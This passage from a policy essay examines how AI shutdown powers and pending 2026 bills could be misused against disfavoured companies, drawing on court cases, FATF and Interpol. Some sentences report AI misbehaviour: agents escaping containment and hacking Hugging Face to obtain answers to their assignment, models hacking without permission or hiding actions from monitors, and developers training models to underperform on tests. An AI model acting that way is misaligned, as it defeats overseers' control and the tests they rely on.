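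These counts are less precise than they look. Two researchers read each article separately, and in 35 of the 100 they initially chose no mechanism in common, then settled their differences by discussion. The counts also depend on how the articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles from researchers' own reading, but in only 3 percent of the 75 that the team sampled from Reuters. The definition is also very broad. It includes hyping a product and ignoring copyright law, neither of which requires influence over a regulator. Birhane and colleagues do not claim to show that any of this conduct changed a rule.

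Yew and Judge explain how a company can use safety research to argue against regulation. A developer promises to add safeguards if tests show that its model has become dangerous. It says the tests are rigorous enough for the public to rely on this promise but too new to be written into law. OpenAI called the science of evaluating AI risks "nascent" in 2023, and in his response to SB 1047, Amodei gave its immaturity as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively. Amodei was arguing for looser rules, whereas Sacks's theory is that Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict ones.

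Yew and Judge base this on public documents and accept that the safety techniques may work. Amodei may have been right that the tests were immature, in which case his advice served both the public and Anthropic. Their argument is more persuasive if a company keeps calling the tests immature while relying on them to reassure its customers.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information, and found little sign that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil-society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as individual businesses did. Companies may leave some of this work to their trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as the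 businesses did. Tran and colleagues did not record what each comment asked for, so their results cannot show whether businesses wanted weaker rules or barriers against rivals. They also did not measure the comments' effect on officials.

Ball argues that technology companies in recent decades have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" and have more often exploited existing rules. His main example is a study of how Amazon grew by working around antitrust law. One company's history is weak evidence for a claim about a whole industry, but OpenAI's retreat from licensing fits the claim. Ball worries more about professions that AI might replace, such as law and medicine. Their members could lobby for a rule that a licensed professional must review an AI system's work, which would create a barrier against AI companies.

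AI companies' attempts to block or weaken rules are much better documented than attempts to use rules against rivals. Companies have often lobbied against regulation openly, in letters and official submissions. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also backed a political fund that has raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports stricter rules. The evidence that companies have sought barriers against rivals is mostly OpenAI's abandoned licensing proposal and its request about Chinese models. Amazon's report on Fable 5 led to a restriction on a competitor, but nothing public shows that Amazon asked for one.

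Neither kind of influence meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because nobody has shown that either moved a particular AI rule away from the public interest. Companies may also support bills to hurt competitors more often than the evidence suggests, because they would never state that motive publicly, whereas they can openly argue that a bill would harm innovation.

The incentives have also changed since the interviews in 2024. A think-tank executive told Wei and colleagues that AI companies were not seeking barriers because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully. That reason no longer applies, since Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of about $65 billion a year by August 2026. An economist gave a more durable reason, saying that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. A compliance bill of $20 million would add only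 2 percent to that cost, but it would be four times the budget of a firm that spends $5 million adapting an open-weight model. A company that wanted to use regulation against small competitors would therefore have to get the rules to cover such firms.

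## Which rules make a ban harder to abuse?

Legislators can limit how easily a minister can use a ban against a critical newspaper, or a company can use one against a rival. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that American policymakers have moved quickly to restrain AI companies while the government's own power to punish those companies has few clear limits. Eight safeguards would add such limits. Each reduces speed, secrecy or coverage, and for some bans the loss may be too great.

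### Deciding what the rule covers

A ban is harder to abuse if it has a measurable trigger, meaning a condition that an outsider can check, such as a drone's weight or the computing power used to train a model. Officials can't stretch such a condition to fit a critic, as they can with a word like "misleading". The people who have to obey the ban must also be able to check the condition. The FAA's 2026 ban on flying within 3,000 feet of Homeland Security vehicles was precise, but only the department knew where the vehicles were.

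The trigger should also apply to every comparable product, or officials could write a precise rule that fits a single company. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* makes this point about two versions of a Meta model, Muse Spark 1.1 and 1.2. Meta plans to publish the weights (the trained parameters) of version 1.2, and the article argues that it makes no sense to exempt it from the testing that version 1.1 went through. A measurable trigger will still miss some dangerous products just below the line and catch some harmless ones just above it, and officials cannot use their judgement to correct either mistake.

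A blanket exemption for the state lets a government escape its own ban. Greece's 2022 spyware law exempted state agencies on terms that the government apparently never set. Parliament could have avoided this by delaying the exemption until the government published the terms. Until then, the ban would have covered the intelligence service too, which would have given ministers a reason to hurry. But police might have to wait for a tool they urgently need, and criminals would learn something about police methods from the published terms.

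Journalists and researchers need exemptions because their work often looks like the conduct that a ban forbids. Texas let professors take drone photographs for research but gave reporters no similar exemption. Defining exemptions by activity is safer than defining them by person, because officials who decide who counts as a journalist can exclude those they dislike. The 2017 amendments to the Wassenaar spyware controls, for example, protect anyone who reports a security flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, whatever their job title. Some people will abuse any such exemption, as when a spyware vendor describes its sales as research, so investigators will have to spend time checking false claims.

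### Making officials give reasons

The public could read the Commerce Department's letter of 12 June 2026 to Anthropic only because Bloomberg published it four days later, according to the Harvard Law Review. Officials who act by private letter can treat two companies differently without either finding out, and can work out their reasons after they have acted. MINT Lab (2026), a research group that studies the ethics of AI, points out that the Pentagon's memo on Anthropic came after two of the three actions it was meant to justify.

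A law could prevent both problems by letting an order take effect only once the agency has published it with reasons. The same rule should apply to the criteria. In October, Conner was still asking who had been allowed to read the US framework for testing AI models.

Some reasons for a ban have to stay secret. If officials had described the Fable 5 jailbreak in June, they would have taught it to attackers. They could put such details in a closed annex for the judge and security-cleared lawyers. But an agency might put everything there, much as the Pentagon blacked out its whole explanation for listing DJI. British courts faced this problem over control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects partly on secret evidence. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled that a suspect must learn enough about the allegations to answer them, even if the sources stay hidden. For an AI model, the public part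 could name the model, the test it failed and the kind of harm that officials fear. Even that would show attackers where to look, so the rules could reasonably let an agency delay publication for a few days while the developer fixes the flaw.

Yick Wo's case was stronger because the fire wardens who had certified his stoves were not the supervisors who refused him a permit. A separate technical evaluator makes a modern ban easier to challenge if it is abused. The evaluator has less reason to fit the findings to a decision that somebody else will make, and a dated report shows what officials knew when they made it. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, is less separate because it belongs to the department that sent the June letter.

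Making the evaluator independent of officials takes time, and few people outside the AI companies can test a frontier model for hacking ability. An independent evaluator would probably hire from those companies and lose staff to them, which is a common cause of regulatory capture. The evaluator may also lack access to intelligence that officials have, so officials should be free to overrule the evaluator if they give their reasons in writing.

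### Making complainants answer for their complaints

In 2003 students posted leaked emails in which employees of Diebold, a voting-machine maker, discussed flaws in its products. Diebold sent copyright notices to internet providers to get the emails taken down. Two students and a non-profit internet provider sued, and in 2004 a federal judge ruled that the company had knowingly misrepresented its rights. Diebold paid $125,000. The critics could win because American copyright law, unlike the Take It Down Act, penalises knowingly false notices.

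A penalty of $125,000 would not deter a large company for long. If a false complaint is worth $1 million to a company and courts catch one in ten such complaints, the company profits on average unless the penalty is above $10 million.

Complainants should also disclose what they stand to gain. When Amazon's chief executive told officials about the flaw in Fable, they could easily have known that his company had invested in Anthropic and competed with it. They would be much less likely to know what a small consultancy with an unnamed client stood to gain. A complaint from an interested party may still be true, and competitors are often best able to spot a danger, but officials should check it before they act.

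Requiring complainants to give their names and penalising false complaints could both silence honest people. An engineer who reports her employer may lose her job if her name gets out, and a victim of a sexual deepfake may fear being penalised for an innocent mistake. An agency can reduce this risk by keeping complainants' names confidential and punishing only deliberate falsehoods, though some people will still not trust the agency.

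### Orders that expire

The FAA meant its January 2026 notice to last for 21 months. If an order lapses after two weeks unless officials renew it, they have to defend it again while people still remember the facts, and the order is less likely to outlast the emergency. But renewal can become routine. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since Jimmy Carter declared it in November 1979. Requiring a judge's approval for any renewal after the first would help.

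Expiry is riskiest for open-weight models because developers lose control of weights once they publish them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). If an order blocking publication lapses because an official missed a deadline, the developer can release the model that evening. A wrongful two-week extension delays the release by only two weeks. This is a good reason to let a judge extend such an order on fairly thin evidence of a grave danger, but a much weaker reason to have orders with no end date, because officials who know the deadline can usually meet it.

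### *Freedman v. Maryland*

Governments resist fast court review more than most safeguards, especially if they have to prove their case. American law has had a model for it since 1965. Maryland required a licence from a board of censors for every film except newsreels. In 1962 Ronald Freedman, who owned a cinema in Baltimore, tested the law by showing *Revenge at Daybreak* without asking the board. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland* describes it as an unobjectionable French film about the Irish revolution. Maryland conceded that the board would have licensed the film, but convicted him for showing it without a licence.

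The U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) overturned the conviction. The justices let states keep licensing films but objected to the procedure. The board had no deadline, and an exhibitor who disagreed had to sue and persuade a judge while the film stayed off the screen. In the only reported case that showed the timing, the first court ruling took four months and victory on appeal took six.

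Maryland's highest court reversed the state's film censorship board in every reported case, so the censors were often wrong. Few exhibitors would find out whether the board was wrong about their film, because a single film was rarely worth a long lawsuit and the distributor could show it in another state. A start-up with one small AI model would face a similar choice between a long lawsuit and releasing the model elsewhere.

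Justice Brennan's opinion set three conditions for a licensing system of this kind:

- The censor must prove that the film is not protected expression.
- Within a short period fixed in advance, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court. Until a judge rules, any restraint may only preserve the existing situation, for the shortest workable time.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

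Under the *Freedman* conditions, a censor who does nothing has to let the film be shown, whereas in Maryland inaction kept it off the screen. The U.S. Supreme Court suggested New York's procedure against obscene books as a model. Under that procedure, the judge held a hearing one day after the parties had set out their positions and ruled within two days of the hearing's end. In 1968 the Court found an ordinance too slow because it allowed officials 50 to 57 days before they went to court.

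Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, would have abolished film censorship. He thought that even a brief injunction gave the state a censor's power. His position is simpler to apply, and for films it has largely prevailed in practice. But if a product might help someone attack a hospital's computers, a government needs a way to stop its release before it does damage, so the *Freedman* compromise is the more useful precedent.

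### Applying *Freedman* to AI licences

Mark (2025) expects American courts to treat a required licence to release AI models as a prior restraint if models or their outputs are speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* therefore recommends clear standards for approval, prompt decisions, access to the courts and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supervised the paper, which the institute presents as a starting point for further work.

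Most of these requirements may not apply to a scheme that doesn't depend on what anyone says. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court let Chicago require permits for large events in its parks without following the *Freedman* timetable, because officials did not consider the organisers' message. The officials still needed adequate standards, and applicants could go to court. Mark thinks safety tests might also be exempt from most of the requirements if they check for dangerous behaviour, such as an AI system seeking power. But a test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon depends on the content of its answer, so a court might apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and to restrict no more than necessary.

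A ban on publishing AI research would face a harder test. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it. Even for hydrogen bombs, the government can cite only one trial court's decision. Mark doubts that the government could show a comparably direct and immediate danger from an AI paper.

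Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would still build First Amendment protections into any licensing system. This is a sensible precaution, because if legislators leave the protections out and judges later decide that weights are speech, the courts could strike down the whole system, possibly during a real emergency.

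If the law had set a seven-day limit, the Commerce Department could still have taken Fable 5 offline on June 12, 2026, but by June 19 it would have had to show a judge its risk evaluation or let the model return. Instead, Fable 5 stayed offline for 18 days, and its return depended on negotiations with the same department that had shut it down.

What the government must prove would need some adjustment for AI models, because no tester can read everything a model might write the way a film censor could watch a whole film. Officials could instead be required to show that a model probably gives attackers substantial help that they cannot already get from other products. This requirement would also have made the department answer Anthropic's claim that rival models could do the same things. Demanding near-certainty would be a mistake, since the only conclusive evidence might be a successful attack.

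A fast hearing would give government lawyers only days to prepare a highly technical case, and the judge little time to learn the subject before deciding it. Under that pressure, many judges would probably defer to whichever official sounded most alarmed. A written report from a separate evaluator would help more than a longer timetable.

### Are model weights speech?

*Freedman* limits the government only when it licenses expression. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) argue in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that a model's weights almost never express anything, because automated training produces them and no person can read them. They also argue that a model's answers are not its makers' speech, since ChatGPT might call Paul the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI disagreed. They compare safety rules to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is lawful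 even though it stops protesters from burning effigies.

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, replies that nobody can read the etched surface of a CD-ROM either. He distinguishes a language model's weights, which are data encoding a large body of human writing, from the algorithms that run the model, which he treats as instructions. People select that writing, and their choices affect the model's answers. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would describe the world differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. Because the Supreme Court protects editors who compile other people's words, Paradis would apply strict scrutiny to laws aimed at the weights of language models.

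The comparison with a disc is weak, because a disc reproduces something that a person recorded, while the same weights can produce contradictory answers. Paradis accepts that weights are much further removed from their sources than a disc is, but doubts that this matters in current law. His point about selection is stronger. Chinese officials audit the training data of AI models to control the ideas in their output, which would make little sense if the data didn't influence those ideas.

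Legal Theory Blog's *Tsesis on Algorithmic Models and the Freedom of Speech* (2026) summarises a law professor's view that machine output lacks the intention and consciousness behind human speech, and that this affects whether the First Amendment covers it. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) bases its case partly on the public's right to information, which a reader could have even if the machine that wrote the text intended nothing.

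Paradis accepts that governments could forbid AI systems to give instructions for making illegal drugs, and Salib and colleagues accept that courts should strike down a law that bans AI systems from criticising the government. They differ mainly over rules about a model's size, development or release, which are what a licence would regulate. The answer may depend on the rule. Officials are regulating what a model does if they restrict it because it can break into computers, but they are regulating ideas if they restrict it because of its political slant.

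If Salib and colleagues are right, the Constitution would not require the *Freedman* timetable for AI licences. Legislators could still enact it, and other parts of American law would support some of the safeguards.

| Safeguard | Support if weights are not speech | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fast court review with the burden on the government | A statute, if legislators pass one | They can also repeal it |
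| Reasons and consistent standards | The general ban on arbitrary agency decisions | Export controls are largely exempt |
| Equal treatment of comparable products | The equal-protection rule that freed Yick Wo | Outside race and a few other grounds, almost any rational reason is enough |
| Notice and a chance to reply | Due process | The D.C. Circuit required DJI to show that a label had broadly shut it out of its business |
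| No punishment for criticism | Free-speech protection for the company's own statements | The company has to prove the motive |

The exemption for export controls is the most serious gap. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary statute on judicial review. A company that received a letter like the one sent to Anthropic could still argue that officials had exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but it could not win merely by showing that they had acted arbitrarily. Congress could close this gap without deciding anything about speech.

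Some protection for speech would remain in any case. In a separate article, Salib accepts that the First Amendment applies, less strictly, to tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers. Salib and colleagues think that even this weaker protection would stop a regulator from rejecting every safety certificate unread or deliberately setting a standard that no model could meet. An official with a grudge would be more likely to do something less obvious, such as approving most applications and delaying his target's.

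### Repairing a rule after people have misused it

Legislators seldom anticipate every abuse, so it matters a great deal whether they can fix a rule later. International bodies have tried to fix rules on terrorist financing and police notices in this way.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It can place a country on a "grey list", which makes foreign banks more cautious about doing business there. In October 2001 it adopted a recommendation on non-profit organisations, now called Recommendation 8, which described them as particularly vulnerable to abuse by terrorists. Some charities had passed money to al-Qaeda, but the wording gave governments a reason to regulate every charity as a suspect.

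Some governments used rules of this kind against critics. In July 2020 it emerged that Serbia's anti-money-laundering agency had asked banks for the transactions of 37 organisations and 20 individuals, including investigative journalists. Officials called the request routine. That December Turkey passed a law that let the interior minister suspend charity staff who faced terrorism charges, even if no court had convicted them. The government presented the law as a response to an FATF evaluation.

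FATF withdrew its claim that charities are particularly vulnerable in 2016, and in 2021 it began studying the unintended consequences of its standards. It revised Recommendation 8 again in 2023. Governments should now identify which organisations are actually at risk, apply measures proportionate to that risk, and avoid unduly disrupting legitimate work. A government can therefore no longer plausibly claim that FATF requires it to treat every charity alike.

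Repairing the standard took 22 years and changed the standard itself more than the national laws based on it. FATF put Turkey on the grey list in October 2021 and urged it to take a risk-based approach to non-profits. It removed Turkey in June 2024, after Turkey had made progress mainly on money laundering and terrorist financing. A grey list works well for punishing governments that regulate too little, but is harder to use against those that regulate too much. Country evaluations will take years to show whether the standard's 2023 text has changed that.

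Interpol, which helps police in nearly 200 countries cooperate, had a similar problem with red notices. A country uses a red notice to ask police elsewhere to find and provisionally arrest someone it wants to extradite. Interpol's constitution forbids it to intervene in political matters, but governments have repeatedly sought notices against dissidents on charges that look ordinary, such as fraud or terrorism.

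In 2016 Interpol set up a task force to review requests for notices before it publishes the notices. New rules in 2017 strengthened the commission that hears complaints. Its decisions now bind Interpol, and it must normally rule within nine months on a request to delete a notice. These reforms apply versions of the separate evaluator and the deadline to Interpol's notices. But the commission often cannot share the evidence with the person named in the notice unless the country that supplied it agrees.

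The reforms stopped only some notices. In August 2017 Spanish police arrested Hamza Yalçın, a Swedish-Turkish journalist, at Turkey's request. He spent nearly two months in custody before Spain refused to extradite him. In November 2018 Thai police arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer who had fled Bahrain and had refugee status in Australia. Interpol's policy forbids red notices against refugees at the request of the country they fled, and Interpol withdrew Bahrain's notice within days. But Bahrain had by then asked Thailand directly to extradite him, so Thailand held him until February 2019.

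Governments also moved to parts of the system with weaker checks. After the 2016 coup attempt, Turkey reported many critics' passports to Interpol as lost or stolen, which could strand a traveller at a border even without a red notice. Interpol's repair has still worked better than FATF's in one respect, because Interpol controls its own database and can refuse a bad request, whereas FATF can only press governments to change their laws. A legislature that wants to be able to repair an AI ban should therefore make sure somebody can refuse or cancel individual orders. New guidelines will help less if the officials who misused the old ones can interpret them freely.

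### Thresholds that go out of date

A fixed trigger may protect critics and small companies at first but fail to cover dangerous models later. Suppose a licence is required for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, and better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer could match the abilities of a model at the original threshold with an eighth of the computing, and would need no licence. A developer could also avoid the licence by stopping training just below the threshold.

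Regulators can update the figure, but ordinary American rulemaking is slow. Mark describes up to 90 days for White House review of a significant draft, usually 30 to 60 days for public comment, and up to 90 more for review of the final text. These steps could take eight months in total, plus the time to write the rule and answer the comments. Congress could exempt an AI agency from some of them.

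Another solution is to base the trigger on what a model can do. The blogger Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, discusses a congressional bill on reporting AI incidents that takes this approach, which he calls tricky but in theory great. Such a trigger goes out of date more slowly than a threshold based on computing power, but somebody has to design and run the tests, and a developer might train a model to do badly on them.

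The two kinds of trigger work better together. A computing threshold could decide which developers must submit to a test, and the result which models need a licence. The law could also let the evaluator lower the computing threshold at short notice. To keep her from using this discretion on one company alone, the new threshold would have to apply to everybody, and it would expire after a few months unless the agency confirmed it through the normal process.

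### Governments that ignore courts

Every safeguard that relies on judges works only if officials obey them. Turkey retried Yüksel Yalçınkaya after he won his case at the European Court of Human Rights, and gave him the same sentence. *The Appellate Void*, published by Lawfare, describes one subtler option for an American president, who could defy lower courts and decline to appeal against their rulings. Higher courts would then have no clear way to intervene.

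Having a ban expire unless a judge extends it can still make it harder for a government to defy the courts, because the government then needs a judge's help to keep the ban in force. If the ban instead lasts until its target wins a lawsuit, the government can ignore the judgment and keep enforcing the ban. Anthropic took its models offline in June because it faced civil and criminal penalties. It would have had much less to fear from an expired order, since prosecutors need a court to convict anyone, and banks, cloud providers and customers could have seen that the order had lapsed.

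These safeguards would not help a company whose government is willing to seize its servers, or one in a country where the ruling party has already replaced the judges. In such countries they may even do harm by making a political decision look like a legal one. Pakistan's content regulator, for example, must give written reasons, but appeals go to a tribunal that the government controls. Before giving such a government a new power to ban AI models, legislators should compare the danger from the models with how that government has used its existing powers.

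## How would current AI proposals withstand misuse?

Congress has never passed a law for taking a dangerous AI model off the market, which is one reason officials used export controls in June 2026. House members introduced two bills to fill that gap, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that bill as pending in committee, and both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January. Semafor reported in September that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were drafting another. Any bill in the next Congress will probably borrow from the existing texts.

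To compare the proposals, suppose two AI companies, Alder and Birch, sell competing models. On Thursday Birch tells the US government that it has found a jailbreak in Alder's model. On Friday an official wants the model withdrawn. He runs whichever department the law puts in charge, and Alder's chief executive has criticised him.

Birch's report might be a false alarm, with the jailbreak exposing only minor software flaws that every rival model would also find. Or the jailbreak might let anyone produce a working attack on hospital computers. The official dislikes Alder, and on Friday he cannot tell which is true. Either way, he could use the export law that the Commerce Department used in June to take the model offline by that evening and keep it offline until he was satisfied.

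### Shutting a model down first and reviewing the order later

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the commerce secretary suspend a model if he finds an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Suspension also requires that the model help with a weapon, commit a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

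In an urgent case, the secretary can issue a provisional order before making that finding. The order requires only a preliminary determination, with no technical assessment. He must normally warn the developer and let it fix the problem first, but he can skip this step if he explains in writing why the danger is too close to wait. He could therefore order Alder's model offline on Friday whether or not the danger was real.

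Alder then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. The secretary must also hand over everything he relied on, which would include Birch's report, and show that adequate evidence supports the order. Anthropic had no such hearing in June. But the secretary may choose the hearing officer, so the department that ordered the shutdown also decides whether it was justified.

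Courts generally may not review a provisional order until the secretary has issued a final one. If Alder asked for a hearing on Friday, the secretary could take 30 days to rule and another seven to issue the final order, so a judge might first see the case after 37 days. If the model earned $100 million a week, Alder would have lost about $530 million by then. The secretary could also let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, and then no court would ever review whether he had good grounds. Fable 5 was offline for 18 days, so its entire shutdown would have fitted within the 37 days before court review.

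The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency power itself, or the secretary's authority, violates the Constitution. Alder, however, would be claiming that the secretary had used a valid power to punish criticism. Judges might read the exception broadly enough to cover that claim, because they are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, but Alder could not be sure that they would.

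Congress would hear about the order much sooner. Four committees must receive a copy within three days, and the secretary may not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. The public might never see the provisional order, because the secretary has to publish only final orders, renewals and rescissions. A final order lasts 90 days, and he can renew it each time he makes a new finding. The federal district court in Washington can set it aside as arbitrary, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling.

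Two details of the bill would help a hostile secretary. He can skip the technical assessment before a formal finding if he hasn't published methods for it, which gives him a reason not to publish any. He also doesn't have to show that Alder's model is more dangerous than its rivals. The bill excludes risks from information that people can easily get elsewhere, but not if the other source is a general-purpose AI model. In the false alarm, Alder might therefore gain little by proving that Birch's own model does the same thing.

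The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives the power to the Department of Homeland Security, which must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The department can act only after an incident outside structured testing. Such incidents include unintended model conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage.

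Birch has reported a flaw rather than an incident, so on a fair reading the official has no power over Alder on Friday. This limit stops both the bad order and the justified one at the first step. If the jailbreak does help people attack hospitals, the department might have to wait for an attack before acting.

However, the bill's other kinds of incident are much vaguer. They include a model concealing an action from a monitoring mechanism, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. The Center for American Progress mentions numerous recent cases of models hacking without permission, so an official could probably find an incident in the records of almost any large developer. Developers would have to supply those records themselves, because the bill makes them report each incident within 15 days. If both Alder and Birch had reported one, the official could act on Alder's and ignore Birch's.

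It is also unclear whether the bill covers the incident its supporters cite. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that legislators pointed to a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that this happened during structured testing, and the government's lawyers could reply that the test ended when the agents escaped.

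After Homeland Security issues an order, Alder has 48 hours to ask it to reconsider, and the department has five days to answer. The bill treats silence as a refusal, whereas under *Freedman* an official who does nothing has to let the film be shown. Alder can also go to the D.C. Circuit, apparently without waiting for the department's answer. But the judges have no deadline to rule, the order has no expiry date, and disobeying it can cost $20 million a day.

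The bill's defenders worry more about whether anyone could stop a model at all. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, points out that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that has escaped human control. The bill's requirement to build an off switch gives officials little to misuse, since it applies to every large developer. TechRepublic raises the opposite worry, that the government could suddenly switch off a model that businesses depend on. The bill partly addresses this by directing the department to consider slowing a system down or moving its users to an earlier version.

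### Asking a judge first

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would have to persuade a court before taking a model offline. The Commerce Department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the danger must come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. A single federal court in Washington would hear the case and could suspend the model for an initial 45 days (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*).

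In the false-alarm case, the official would need government lawyers to sign a petition, and the judge would then ask what the jailbreak had produced. The order would probably fail before Alder lost any customers. The draft also requires the judge to decide every question "without deference" to the department, so the official's position would give him no advantage.

A justified order would take longer, though how much longer is hard to predict because the leaked text left some of its time limits bracketed or blank. American judges can issue temporary orders within hours on thin evidence, but they are less likely to do so under a law that requires a detailed case and allows no deference. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Nathan Calvin of Encode noticed that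 the draft requires the court to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public, but doesn't require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and "should be guarded against abuse", but accepted that the standard for using it must not be so high that nobody ever does. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the danger of abuse seriously but thinks the government has to take the model down first and argue later, because some AI accidents may be impossible to undo. He suspects Anthropic of putting its business interests first. The company does have an interest, since it was subject to two such decisions in 2026, but that experience also taught it how the power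 can go wrong.

Cimino and Mowshowitz disagree mainly about which mistake is worse when the facts are unknown. Suppose each week offline costs Alder and its customers $100 million, and an attack would do $1 billion in damage, the threshold in both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft. A one-week suspension is worth its cost if its chance of preventing the attack is more than one in ten. For a five-week suspension, the chance would have to be more than one in two. If the possible harm is much greater, as Mowshowitz fears, much weaker evidence would justify a suspension. Whatever the figures, a short suspension is easier to justify on thin evidence than a long one. This favours taking the model offline on Friday and putting the evidence before a judge within about a week. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft provides for this.

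### A ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, would outlaw a whole class of systems. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

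A new cabinet-level agency, advised by a board of experts, would enforce the ban. All advanced AI development would have to stop until the agency had working rules and a review process. Companies that broke the ban would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

The pause would be hard to use against Alder in particular. It would stop both Alder's next model and Birch's, so Birch could not gain an advantage by complaining, and the official would have no permission to grant or withhold. The pause would apply to everyone in the business, as San Francisco's rule against night-time laundry work did.

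The definition of superintelligence is easier to misuse. Leading models already match or beat most people at many intellectual tasks, so an official could argue that Alder's model was illegal without mentioning the jailbreak. He could make the same argument about Birch's model, so he could choose which company to pursue. The agency would also supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems, which a court could not reverse as it could a wrongful suspension. The sponsors' summary mentions no way for a developer to challenge the agency's classification before its model is destroyed. Prosecutors would still need a conviction to send anyone to prison.

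Sanders and Casar can answer that a treaty-like ban on a very dangerous technology needs severe penalties, and they compare theirs with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is weaker because a banned model is harder to recognise than a bomb. The bill would be much harder to misuse if it listed the tests for deciding whether a system is illegal, applied them to every developer and required a judge's approval before anyone destroyed anything.

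### Evaluators that companies pay

A different approach gives most of the work to private regulators. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed that governments set the goals and license private regulators, and that AI companies have to buy regulation from one of them. Ball's version is voluntary, and companies that join get protection from some lawsuits.

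Under these schemes, Birch's report would go to the private regulator that oversees Alder, and the regulator would test the claim. The official could not withdraw the model directly, though he could threaten the regulator's own licence. In the false alarm, the regulator could report that the flaw was trivial. If the danger were real, how quickly the regulator acted would depend on its testers, and in Ball's scheme Alder could give up its legal protection and keep selling the model. Private regulators therefore need a government emergency power behind them, which brings back the risk of abuse.

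The FRONTIER Act combines the two. It requires the largest developers to hire licensed evaluators, who must report an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors. If an evaluator refused to confirm Birch's claim, Alder could use that as evidence, but the secretary could issue his order without asking the evaluator. The evaluator might also hesitate to contradict him, because an official the secretary appoints can revoke its licence.

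Anthropic's draft has no licences at all, which makes evaluators harder for officials to misuse. Evaluators would instead register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that they would then compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Companies with something to hide could therefore misuse evaluators more easily.

Companies could also exploit the way these bills override state law. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the FRONTIER Act, points out that the ban on state safety rules doesn't depend on the federal duties that replace them. If an industry group persuaded a court to strike down the federal transparency duties on free-speech grounds, the ban would remain, and developers would be free of both the state rules and those duties. The commentary says one added sentence would fix this. Anthropic argued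 in June that Congress should override state law only if it enacts a rigorous federal regime. Its critics think the October draft fell short of that standard, and the company has promised to rewrite the wording on state law.

### Can an official go around the new law?

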